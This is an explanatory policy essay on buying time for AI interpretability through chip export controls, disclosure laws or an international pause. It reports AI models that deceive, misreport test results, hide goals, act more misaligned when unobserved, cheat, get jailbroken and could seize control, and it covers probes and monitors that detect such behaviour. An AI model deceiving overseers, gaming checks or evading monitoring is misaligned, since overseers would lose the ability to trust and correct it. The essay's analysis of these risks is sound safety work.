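# Buying Time for AI Interpretability: Chip Controls and Disclosure Rules Versus a Pause

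## What interpretability is, and three ways to gain time for it

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations as well as its outputs. It matters for safety because AI companies cannot yet explain in detail why a model gives one answer rather than another, while models grow more capable every few months. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that researchers needed more time to understand how models work, and that restricting chip sales to China could help provide it. Others see the same problem and want AI development to stop altogether.

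Both camps focus mainly on large language models, which take in text and produce text. They focus especially on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability so far.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A programmer can usually trace what an ordinary program does to an instruction that somebody wrote. Nobody writes a language model's behaviour this way. Developers choose an architecture (the general layout of the calculation), a body of training data, and an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The result is billions of unlabelled numbers that together can summarise a contract or write a poem. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but not the plant's exact shape.

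The developer can print every one of these numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who started much of this research, compares the weights to a compiled program (the machine code that a computer runs) for which no source code exists. Interpretability researchers are trying to recover something like that source code. They work with the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and with the activations, the temporary numbers that the model computes for each piece of text.

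### Features, circuits and probes

Researchers can look for meaning in single neurons, the smallest computing units in a network. This worked fairly well in models that classify images, where they found neurons that responded to cars or wheels. But in language models, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, usually across many neurons, that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as the city of Dallas or the act of hedging. To find them, they commonly train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a very long list of components while using only a few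 at a time, which pushes each component towards a single concept. Anthropic mapped over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a group of features that act on one another to carry out a step of the model's computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model answers "Austin", but the answer alone doesn't show whether it worked out the state first or had memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, as it completed a sentence version of this question.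 They drew an attribution graph, a diagram whose points are features and whose lines show how strongly each feature drives the next. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features pushed the model towards saying "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" towards the answer that skipped "Texas".

Such a graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely alone, and made the model name other state capitals. In a more telling test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas is real. *ADAG*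 (2026), a paper on automating this kind of analysis, found evidence of very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company. The example is a favourable one, though, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A probe is a much simpler tool. It is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether some property is present. Researchers collect many texts with known labels, say honest and deceptive answers, record the activations that each text produces, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the basic version, the linear probe, the activations at one layer of the network and one position in the text form a list of numbers *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

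score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* the constant, and σ the squeezing function. In the Dallas case, a probe trained on sentences about different states could detect that the model is representing Texas, without explaining how Texas leads to Austin. A circuit explains at least part of that mechanism, but a probe takes little enough computation to run continuously. Whether one probe can recognise lying in general depends on whether anything consistent happens inside a model whenever it lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this question about the whole approach.

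### Why outputs may not reveal deception

Developers already test models by talking to them and watching what they do, and this catches many faults. Deception is harder to detect this way because a deceptive model may give false answers. Amodei compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists, which is not useless but is unreliable.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studies knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them false. It counts a model as believing something only on specified evidence, such as what the conversation contains or what the model's training must have taught it. Anyone who reads the whole exchange can catch some of these falsehoods, such as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user it passed, but others can't be detected from the text. The researchers tested two models,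 only one of which had a particular hidden goal from its training. Both used the same form of words to deny having it, so a reader could not have told which model was lying, although a probe on the activations usually could.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. This helps only as long as the written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues call that link fragile, partly because developers have several times accidentally put pressure on the written reasoning during training. Anthropic says its interpretability team's work includes finding cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing.

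A developer who trains a model by rewarding honest-looking answers may get an honest model or one that has learned to look honest, and the two can score the same on every behavioural test. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like exam questions that a teacher keeps out of the practice papers. The check stays useful only if developers don't train on its results, since doing so may teach the model to pass the check too.

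### Export controls, transparency rules and pauses

Chip export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to named countries. The United States has been expanding its controls on China since October 2022. They work mainly through licences, which sellers must get from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, before shipping a covered chip. The bureau reviews applications for the strongest chips with a presumption of denial. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened this for a middle tier, the Nvidia H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau now judges sales of these chips to China case by case. Among other conditions, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half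 of what it ships to customers in the United States.

For years the controls covered chip sales but not remote use, so a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement in November to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. The January rule caps the middle tier at just under 21,000 units a chip, so the threshold equals about 570 chips at that cap.

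Chips attract this attention because AI developers need compute, the processing capacity chips provide, to train models, run them for customers and test ideas for new ones. Advanced chips are also easier to control than talent or published research, which readily cross borders. They are physical goods, and they come from a short supply chain of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by a company that competes with the Chinese developers it discusses, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI and argues that China cannot yet make enough good chips for itself, in part because it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines.

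Transparency rules are laws that require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, tests or incidents, but not to get approval before releasing a model. A company might have to publish its plan for handling dangerous capabilities and say whether it followed the plan. Amodei counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among such laws. He contrasts them with aircraft regulation, where a regulator tests a design and can stop it from flying. Under a transparency rule, only customers, employees, competitors or legislators acting on the information can restrain a company.

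A pause is a halt to developing more capable frontier models. It need not affect models already in use, and safety research can continue. One company can pause on its own, without a law or a treaty, but its competitors can carry on and overtake it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects pausing as a general policy but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

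A universal pause would bind every frontier developer, in China as well as the United States. No developer would fall behind by complying, but governments would have to agree on what to forbid. They would also need a way to check that nobody was training a forbidden model in secret, and none exists. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told CNN in June that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

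Pacing is milder than either kind of pause. Developers keep training new models but deliberately go more slowly than they could, so that safety work has time to catch up.

### What a lead is, and how a follower closes it

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. If a Chinese company matches in January 2028 what an American company could do in January 2027, the American lead was twelve months. The leader can use part of its lead for safety work by slowing down while ahead. If a leader with a twelve-month lead halts development for five months, it has seven months left, provided the follower's speed does not change. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, and called such estimates uncertain.

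Followers can catch up through their own research. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, and Anthropic grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent. But finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which need compute, so chip controls are supposed to slow research as well as training. Followers may then try to get around the controls by renting chips abroad or smuggling them. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

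Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A follower can do it to a competitor by sending the stronger model many questions and training its own model on the replies. The follower then gets some of the results of the leader's research without repeating the work. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation gives the follower only part of the leader's advantage, and doing it well still requires compute.

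Stealing a model's weights would go further, because the thief would have the model itself. The developer would lose its lead in that model in an afternoon, though the thief would still need chips to run it and the knowledge to build the next one. A developer's lead therefore depends partly on its computer security. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists well-resourced states among the likely attackers.

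### One premise, three conclusions

The people in this dispute agree that AI models are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to understand them. In 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence. He was especially worried about reaching what he calls powerful AI, comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", without knowing how it works. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* raised a more specific concern, that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors and that this kind of progress could be too fast for people to understand and control the result.

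From this premise Amodei concluded in 2025 that governments should slow rivals with chip controls, protecting a lead that democracies could later use to work on safety. He favored transparency rules at home but no pause. Pause advocates conclude that everyone, including the leaders, should halt frontier development. Since September 2026 Amodei has held that the leading companies must also slow down, by pacing development rather than halting it, while the chip controls on China stay in place.

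## The case for slowing rivals

Amodei made the case for slowing rivals in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thinks that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can still change the order in which things happen, so that interpretability matures before powerful AI arrives. Written out in full, with the steps he leaves implicit, his argument has eight premises and a conclusion:

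1. A model's outputs cannot reliably show whether it is inclined to deceive people or seek power. A good enough look inside the model could.
2. Powerful AI will be central to the economy and to national security, and it will act with great autonomy. It is unacceptable to deploy it while nobody understands how it works.
3. On its present course, interpretability will probably become a dependable diagnostic tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years.
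4. Powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so it may well arrive before the MRI.
5. Without chip controls, the United States and China will reach powerful AI at about the same time, and their rivalry will then make any slowdown practically impossible.
6. Effective and well-enforced chip controls can give democracies a lead of one or two years.
7. Democracies could spend part of that lead on interpretability and other safety work, and still reach powerful AI before China does.
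8. Interpretability is advancing so fast that even one or two more years could decide whether the MRI essentially works in time.

Amodei argues that governments should restrict chip sales to China to create a "security buffer", and that democracies should use some of that extra time to improve interpretability before building truly powerful AI.

The argument requires only a serious chance that powerful AI will arrive in 2027 or that models will be deceptive, because Amodei thinks the controls are worth having anyway, to keep democracies ahead. Premises 5 to 7 are the most open to doubt because they predict how governments and companies will behave.

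Amodei uses "MRI" to mean a checkup that would very probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problem, and scan it again. He describes an early sign of promise, an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The tools can evidently help diagnose flaws, though the exercise doesn't show how many teams would have failed without them.

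### Research, disclosure and chips

Amodei asks for three things. The first is more interpretability research, which would bring an "MRI" for AI models closer. He urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it, and academics to join in, since much of the work needs little compute. He adds that Anthropic intends to sell interpretability to industries that will pay for explanations of a model's decisions, and that competitors who dislike this prospect should invest in the research too.

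Second, he wants a law that makes companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were behaving more responsibly. He hopes this would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer.

He does not want a law that requires brain scans because, he argues, the practice is so new that nobody knows what such a law should ask companies to do. This was a good reason in 2025. Lawmakers would have had to choose a method, a list of faults and a pass mark when no method had proved reliable. A model that passed a poor scan might have looked safer than it was. A legal pass mark would also tempt companies to train their models to pass the scan.

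In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei also warned that laws could share a fault of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which had repeatedly drawn lines that seemed important at the time and silly later. Such laws could waste effort on tests that improve nothing and provoke a backlash against safety rules in general. He would rather start with disclosure, so that evidence about the risks can accumulate, and then add narrow rules as strong as the evidence warrants.

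Disclosure gains time for interpretability only if it persuades someone to slow down. So Amodei relies mainly on his third request, chip controls, to gain time.

### How a lead becomes time for safety research

Call the lead *L* and the share of it that the leader spends *s*. Safety research gains *sL*, and the leader keeps a lead of (1 − *s*)*L*. Suppose that American companies could reach powerful AI in January 2027, and that chip controls hold Chinese companies back until January 2029. The lead is then 24 months, and the Americans can divide it in different ways:

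| Share spent (*s*) | Americans reach powerful AI | Time gained for safety research (*sL*) | Lead left, (1 − *s*)*L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 2027 | none | 24 months |
| 1/4 | July 2027 | 6 months | 18 months |
| 1/2 | January 2028 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | January 2029 | 24 months | none |

In the first row, the controls work perfectly, but interpretability gains no extra time before the first powerful AI, because the American models arrive exactly when they would have without controls. Amodei's policy therefore has two stages. Governments first slow the rivals so that the leaders can slow down later, and interpretability gets its extra time only in the second stage.

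A government can restrict chips today, but the companies and governments in the lead choose *s* later, when they are close to an extraordinarily valuable technology and have a strong incentive to choose zero. Amodei concedes much of this in his eleventh footnote. He is "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries could slow down to address a risk, because AI is worth so much money, and he compares trying to stopping a freight train with one's toe. He thinks slowing down would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous. In April 2025 he did not believe such evidence existed, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of it.

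This argument is nearly circular. The leaders won't slow down without evidence, which will probably come from interpretability, which needs the time that a slowdown would provide. Amodei can escape the circle if immature tools find the evidence early, and one result from 2025 suggests that they might. He reports that when Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour became more misaligned (further from what its developers intended). Findings like this could persuade people well before interpretability tools are mature. But when Amodei came to support slowing the leaders, in September 2026, he gave two reasons that did not come from interpretability: the acceleration of AI progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task.

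The footnote can go into the calculation as a probability. If *p* is the chance that the leaders agree to slow down, the expected time for safety research is *p* × *sL*. Amodei gives no figure for *p*. With an illustrative *p* of one in ten, and a 24-month lead of which the leaders would use half if they agreed, the expected time is 1.2 months, or about five weeks. Doubling the lead would double that, but so would raising *p* to two in ten. Chip controls may raise *p* somewhat, since Amodei thinks it would be practically zero in a tied race, but most of the work of raising it would remain.

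A company that is 24 months ahead of China may be only three months ahead of another American company. If it slows down alone, it can delay for three months before it loses first place, and after that its caution no longer determines when powerful AI arrives. For a longer delay, all the companies ahead of China have to slow down together. In January 2026 Amodei proposed handling the race among companies in democracies under a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation. He did not explain in that proposal how the framework would set a pace, and the disclosure rules he had asked for in 2025 would not set one.

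### Could controls help if nobody slows down?

A comfortable lead may make companies less hasty. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic warns that if Chinese companies are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip prudent testing. Governments might also hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind.

But if a company with a comfortable lead tests a model for three more months, it releases the model three months later and uses up part of its lead, whether or not anyone calls that a slowdown. If it keeps the original release date, the benefit has to come from moving people and compute from capabilities to safety research, which will usually delay the next model instead. Reduced pressure is better understood as a reason *s* might rise above zero than as a separate route.

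This reason is also limited, because China is only one source of the pressure. American companies compete with one another for customers, investors and staff, and Amodei expected this commercial race to keep intensifying. Chip controls do not relieve that competition, but they may make governments worry less about China, which could make them more willing to pass rules that bind every American company at once.

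Controls may instead help by delaying the second builder of powerful AI. In the example, a Chinese system arrives in January 2029 however the Americans use their lead. Without controls, Amodei would have expected one in January 2027. Researchers would have two years to study the first powerful systems, and perhaps to use them in their research, before a Chinese developer had one. If the researchers published their methods, that developer could adopt them.

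Slowing a second builder has a real benefit, which is larger if that builder would have been careless. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures concern misuse and openness, though, and are little evidence of which country's models are more likely to have hidden goals.

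Slowing the second developer of powerful AI cannot prevent or delay a danger that begins with the first, such as an AI that deceives its developers. The second developer could also be American. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that several American companies would definitely have enough chips for powerful AI in 2026 or 2027. Chip controls on China would not delay any of these companies.

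### Do the dates fit?

If the MRI for AI took five to ten years from April 2025, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. Amodei's early dates for powerful AI were 2026 and 2027, so without a slowdown the MRI would come three to nine years too late. If democracies had a lead of one or two years and used all of it to slow down, powerful AI would arrive between 2027 and 2029, and the MRI would still be one to eight years late.

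Amodei proposes that democracies use only part of their lead, so that they stay ahead. If they used half, powerful AI would arrive between the middle of 2026 and 2028, and the interpretability "MRI" would be two to eight and a half years late. A two-year buffer is enough only if interpretability would otherwise be at most two years late.

These calculations are somewhat unfair to Amodei because they compare his forecast for the MRI with the earliest dates he thought plausible for powerful AI. Later dates shrink the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic expected transformative AI, its term for much the same thing, to have arrived by 2028. If it arrived that year and democracies used a full two-year lead, they would have until 2030, the most optimistic date for the MRI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below 10%. Amodei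 told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that he was 90% confident it would arrive within ten years, a much looser claim than "as soon as 2026 or 2027".

Amodei argues that interpretability is not all or nothing, since every advance makes it easier to see inside models and diagnose their problems. This is a better answer than moving the dates. He points out that by April 2025, when he was writing, researchers could trace a network's steps of reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. If one year can bring that much progress, another is worth having even if the diagnostic tools are still unfinished at the end of it. He adds in a footnote that other safety techniques would also benefit from the extra time.

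He also gives a nearer target. Anthropic wants interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This nearly closes the gap in timing, because if powerful AI arrives in 2027, the tool would arrive the same year, and a buffer would leave time to improve it. It is still a weaker standard than the MRI, and how much weaker depends on which problems the tool misses. Detecting most problems removes most of the risk if the missed ones are a random sample of ordinary faults. But if the tool tends to miss cases in which a model conceals something, it could have a high detection rate and still miss the fault Amodei fears most. His claim that every advance helps is therefore strongest for ordinary faults. A partial advance in detecting concealment could even do harm if developers trusted a clean scan too much.

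### Why democracies must stay ahead

Amodei rules out the option in the bottom row of the table, which gives safety research the most time. He wants some lead to remain when powerful AI arrives, because he thinks it would be disastrous for an authoritarian state to get there first or at the same time. This argument predates the idea of a security buffer, and it limits how much of the buffer can be used.

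Amodei set out part of this case in January 2025, in reply to people who thought DeepSeek had proved chip controls useless by coming close to American models at a lower cost. He said such savings were normal. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of any given level of capability to about a quarter every year, and DeepSeek's model was roughly on that trend. Companies put these savings into training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because smarter models are worth so much. So AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

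DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the relevant Nvidia generation. Amodei thought it had bought many of them legally, some before the United States banned them, and that others had probably been smuggled. He doubted that smuggling could ever supply millions of chips, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but hardly a hundred billion. In his view, American companies would certainly have millions of chips, and well-enforced export controls would determine whether Chinese companies did too.

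If China got the chips, it and the United States would both have powerful AI, in what he called a bipolar world. He didn't expect the balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a large industrial base. If China didn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. Since AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, that temporary lead might become lasting.

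The January 2025 essay treats a lead as something to keep and enlarge, and it contains no argument about time for safety research. Amodei did not suggest using some of the lead for that purpose until three months later. The two uses conflict. If AI helps to build better AI, a leader's advantage grows as it keeps working, so stopping for six months loses both six months of lead and the growth the lead would have had in that time. The simple formula (1 − *s*)*L* omits this lost growth. The same feedback could give cautious developers a longer lead to use, but only if they first let it run for a while, and interpretability has trouble keeping up with that kind of progress.

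A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that AI could remove a limit on dictators' power. Dictators have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and there are some things people will refuse to do. AI could make sense of all the world's electronic communications, direct swarms of armed drones, and tailor propaganda to each person using what it had learned about them over years. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is strong in AI and already has an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Even if several countries had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, he argues, each government could still repress its own population permanently.

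He also considers whether a country in second place could protect itself. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter an attack, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He thinks other defences, such as those against drones or hacking, would require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. If he is right, a small remaining lead matters a great deal, and democracies should keep *s* well below one.

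The argument is about who holds the power, and a democratic government could abuse it too. Amodei accepts this. He lists democracies and AI companies among the possible abusers, and wants an absolute ban on governments using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. Mowshowitz strongly supports the chip controls but is less comfortable with the contrast between democracies and their rivals. He thinks anyone asked which country was most likely to use AI to impose its will on others would presumably have to answer the United States.

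*The Adolescence of Technology* also returns to the buffer. In it, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, and nobody could make them comply with an agreement. He thinks a "slight moderation" is possible. Democracies would deny China chips and chipmaking machines for a few years and use that time to build powerful AI more carefully. In a footnote he doubts that this can last longer than a few years, since China will eventually make its own chips. The democracies' lead would then shrink even if they never used it to slow down. If leaders wait for compelling evidence of danger before slowing down, little of that lead may remain when the evidence comes.

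People also disagree about how much evidence the leaders should wait for before slowing down. Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic's position was that developers should assume AI might be very hard to make safe until they had sufficient evidence that it was not. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than anyone yet had. Under the 2023 rule, the leaders would slow down by default until they could show that their models were safe, whereas under the later one they continue at full speed until somebody shows that the models are dangerous. A working MRI could show which is true, so the choice of rule matters most before one exists.

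## The case for halting frontier development everywhere

Pause advocates would hold every developer in the world to the burden of proof that Anthropic accepted in 2023. They conclude that nobody should build more capable frontier models until somebody can show that doing so is safe. Their chief fear is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.

### From ignorance to a halt

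One of the fullest versions of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use it to justify a treaty. Step by step, it runs:

1. Because models are opaque, nobody can say with confidence how one would act in situations unlike its training, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal.
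2. Present training methods do not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. Users can still jailbreak frontier models, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts.
3. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at everything, and they may succeed within years, especially once AI can do AI research.
4. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could permanently take control from humanity, so nobody would get a second attempt.
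5. Nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model. A developer who waits for signs of danger may see them too late.
6. Even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than people accept from any other technology.
7. Those who want to build superintelligence must therefore show first that it is safe. Until they do, nobody should build it, and because one careless developer would endanger everyone, the halt has to cover every country.

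Amodei accepts much of the first three steps. The fourth is why advocates of a halt won't treat AI like other dangerous technologies. Engineers learned to build safe aircraft partly by studying crashes, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems in alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. A developer would have to get such a system right the first time, using methods tested only on weaker ones.

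The sixth step needs a probability of catastrophe, and opacity alone does not supply one, because not knowing what a model will do is compatible with a 1% chance or a 90% chance. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is far gloomier, describing catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. But the argument for a halt is meant to work for readers who think 10% is closer to the truth.

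### From a six-month pause to a ban

Advocates have asked for halts of very different lengths. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories were supposed to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but they did not pause.

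The institute's October 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on superintelligence that would end only when most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. This puts the burden of proof on the developers. Under the 2023 letter, by contrast, development could have resumed after six months regardless of what anyone had learned.

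PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants a treaty to stop training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies politicians, wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home and prevent its development abroad. It expects nothing from the companies, and its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* dismisses Anthropic's conditional talk of a pause as public relations.

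A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because nobody knows which training run would produce it. A workable ban has to stop development earlier, at a point inspectors can measure, and the usual proposal is a limit on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a ban and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed, with fifteen articles and commentary.

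### What the agreement would forbid

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They propose these limits as a starting point for negotiators:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of approval and monitoring |
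| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or safety testing |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below what companies already use. By the middle of 2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that for DeepSeek-V3. People could keep using these models, but for a while any new general model would probably be weaker than the old ones. The limit is deliberately low to allow for error about where danger begins and for better methods that get more out of each operation.

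Those methods are also why the agreement restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the agreement lets anyone use that many without permission. A cap on compute alone would therefore fail within a few years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

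The agreement would therefore forbid or supervise research into more efficient training, training spread across hidden sites, and better AI chips. It would not restrict interpretability research or work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. Interpretability researchers could go on studying the large models that already exist. If a discovery about how models work also showed how to train better ones, an international body would have to decide whether the researchers could publish it.

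### How inspectors would track the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a chip common in AI data centres, and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen to match the training limits. At the best realistic speed, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Dividing the limits by this speed gives:

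- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Somebody with a cluster just under the limit could quickly train a small model but would need two years to reach the forbidden range.

New chips are easier to track than old ones, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. To find chips already sold, governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informers. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

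Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. They could monitor power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to check that the owner had described it truthfully. They could connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

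### How governments would enforce it

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both agree. Any member country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But either power could block an inspection of its own territory, so Scher and colleagues also rely on other checks. Each power would run its own intelligence effort, and members would offer asylum to people who report violations. Scher and colleagues also note that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

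Penalties would start with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" against a country developing superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the agreement's conditions. The commentary cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

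Such a threat is believable against a small country. Carrying it out against China or the United States could mean war between nuclear powers, so the agreement would hold between those two only if each government saw superintelligence as a danger to itself. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to see it that way once they understand the risk. To discourage withdrawal, the agreement would also require a departing country to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and others might still attack if it resumed development.

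### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The agreement describes where governments should end up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed an order in which to act. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave it on 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay appeared:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious.
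2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless. Then develop as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down (Plan B).

For the second step, Lifland would accept either Plan S, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, or Plan A, his group's own proposal, which AI Futures Project describes in its scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and advance together. If either side breaks the deal, the other can threaten its computing centres. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, said development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just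 a single year".

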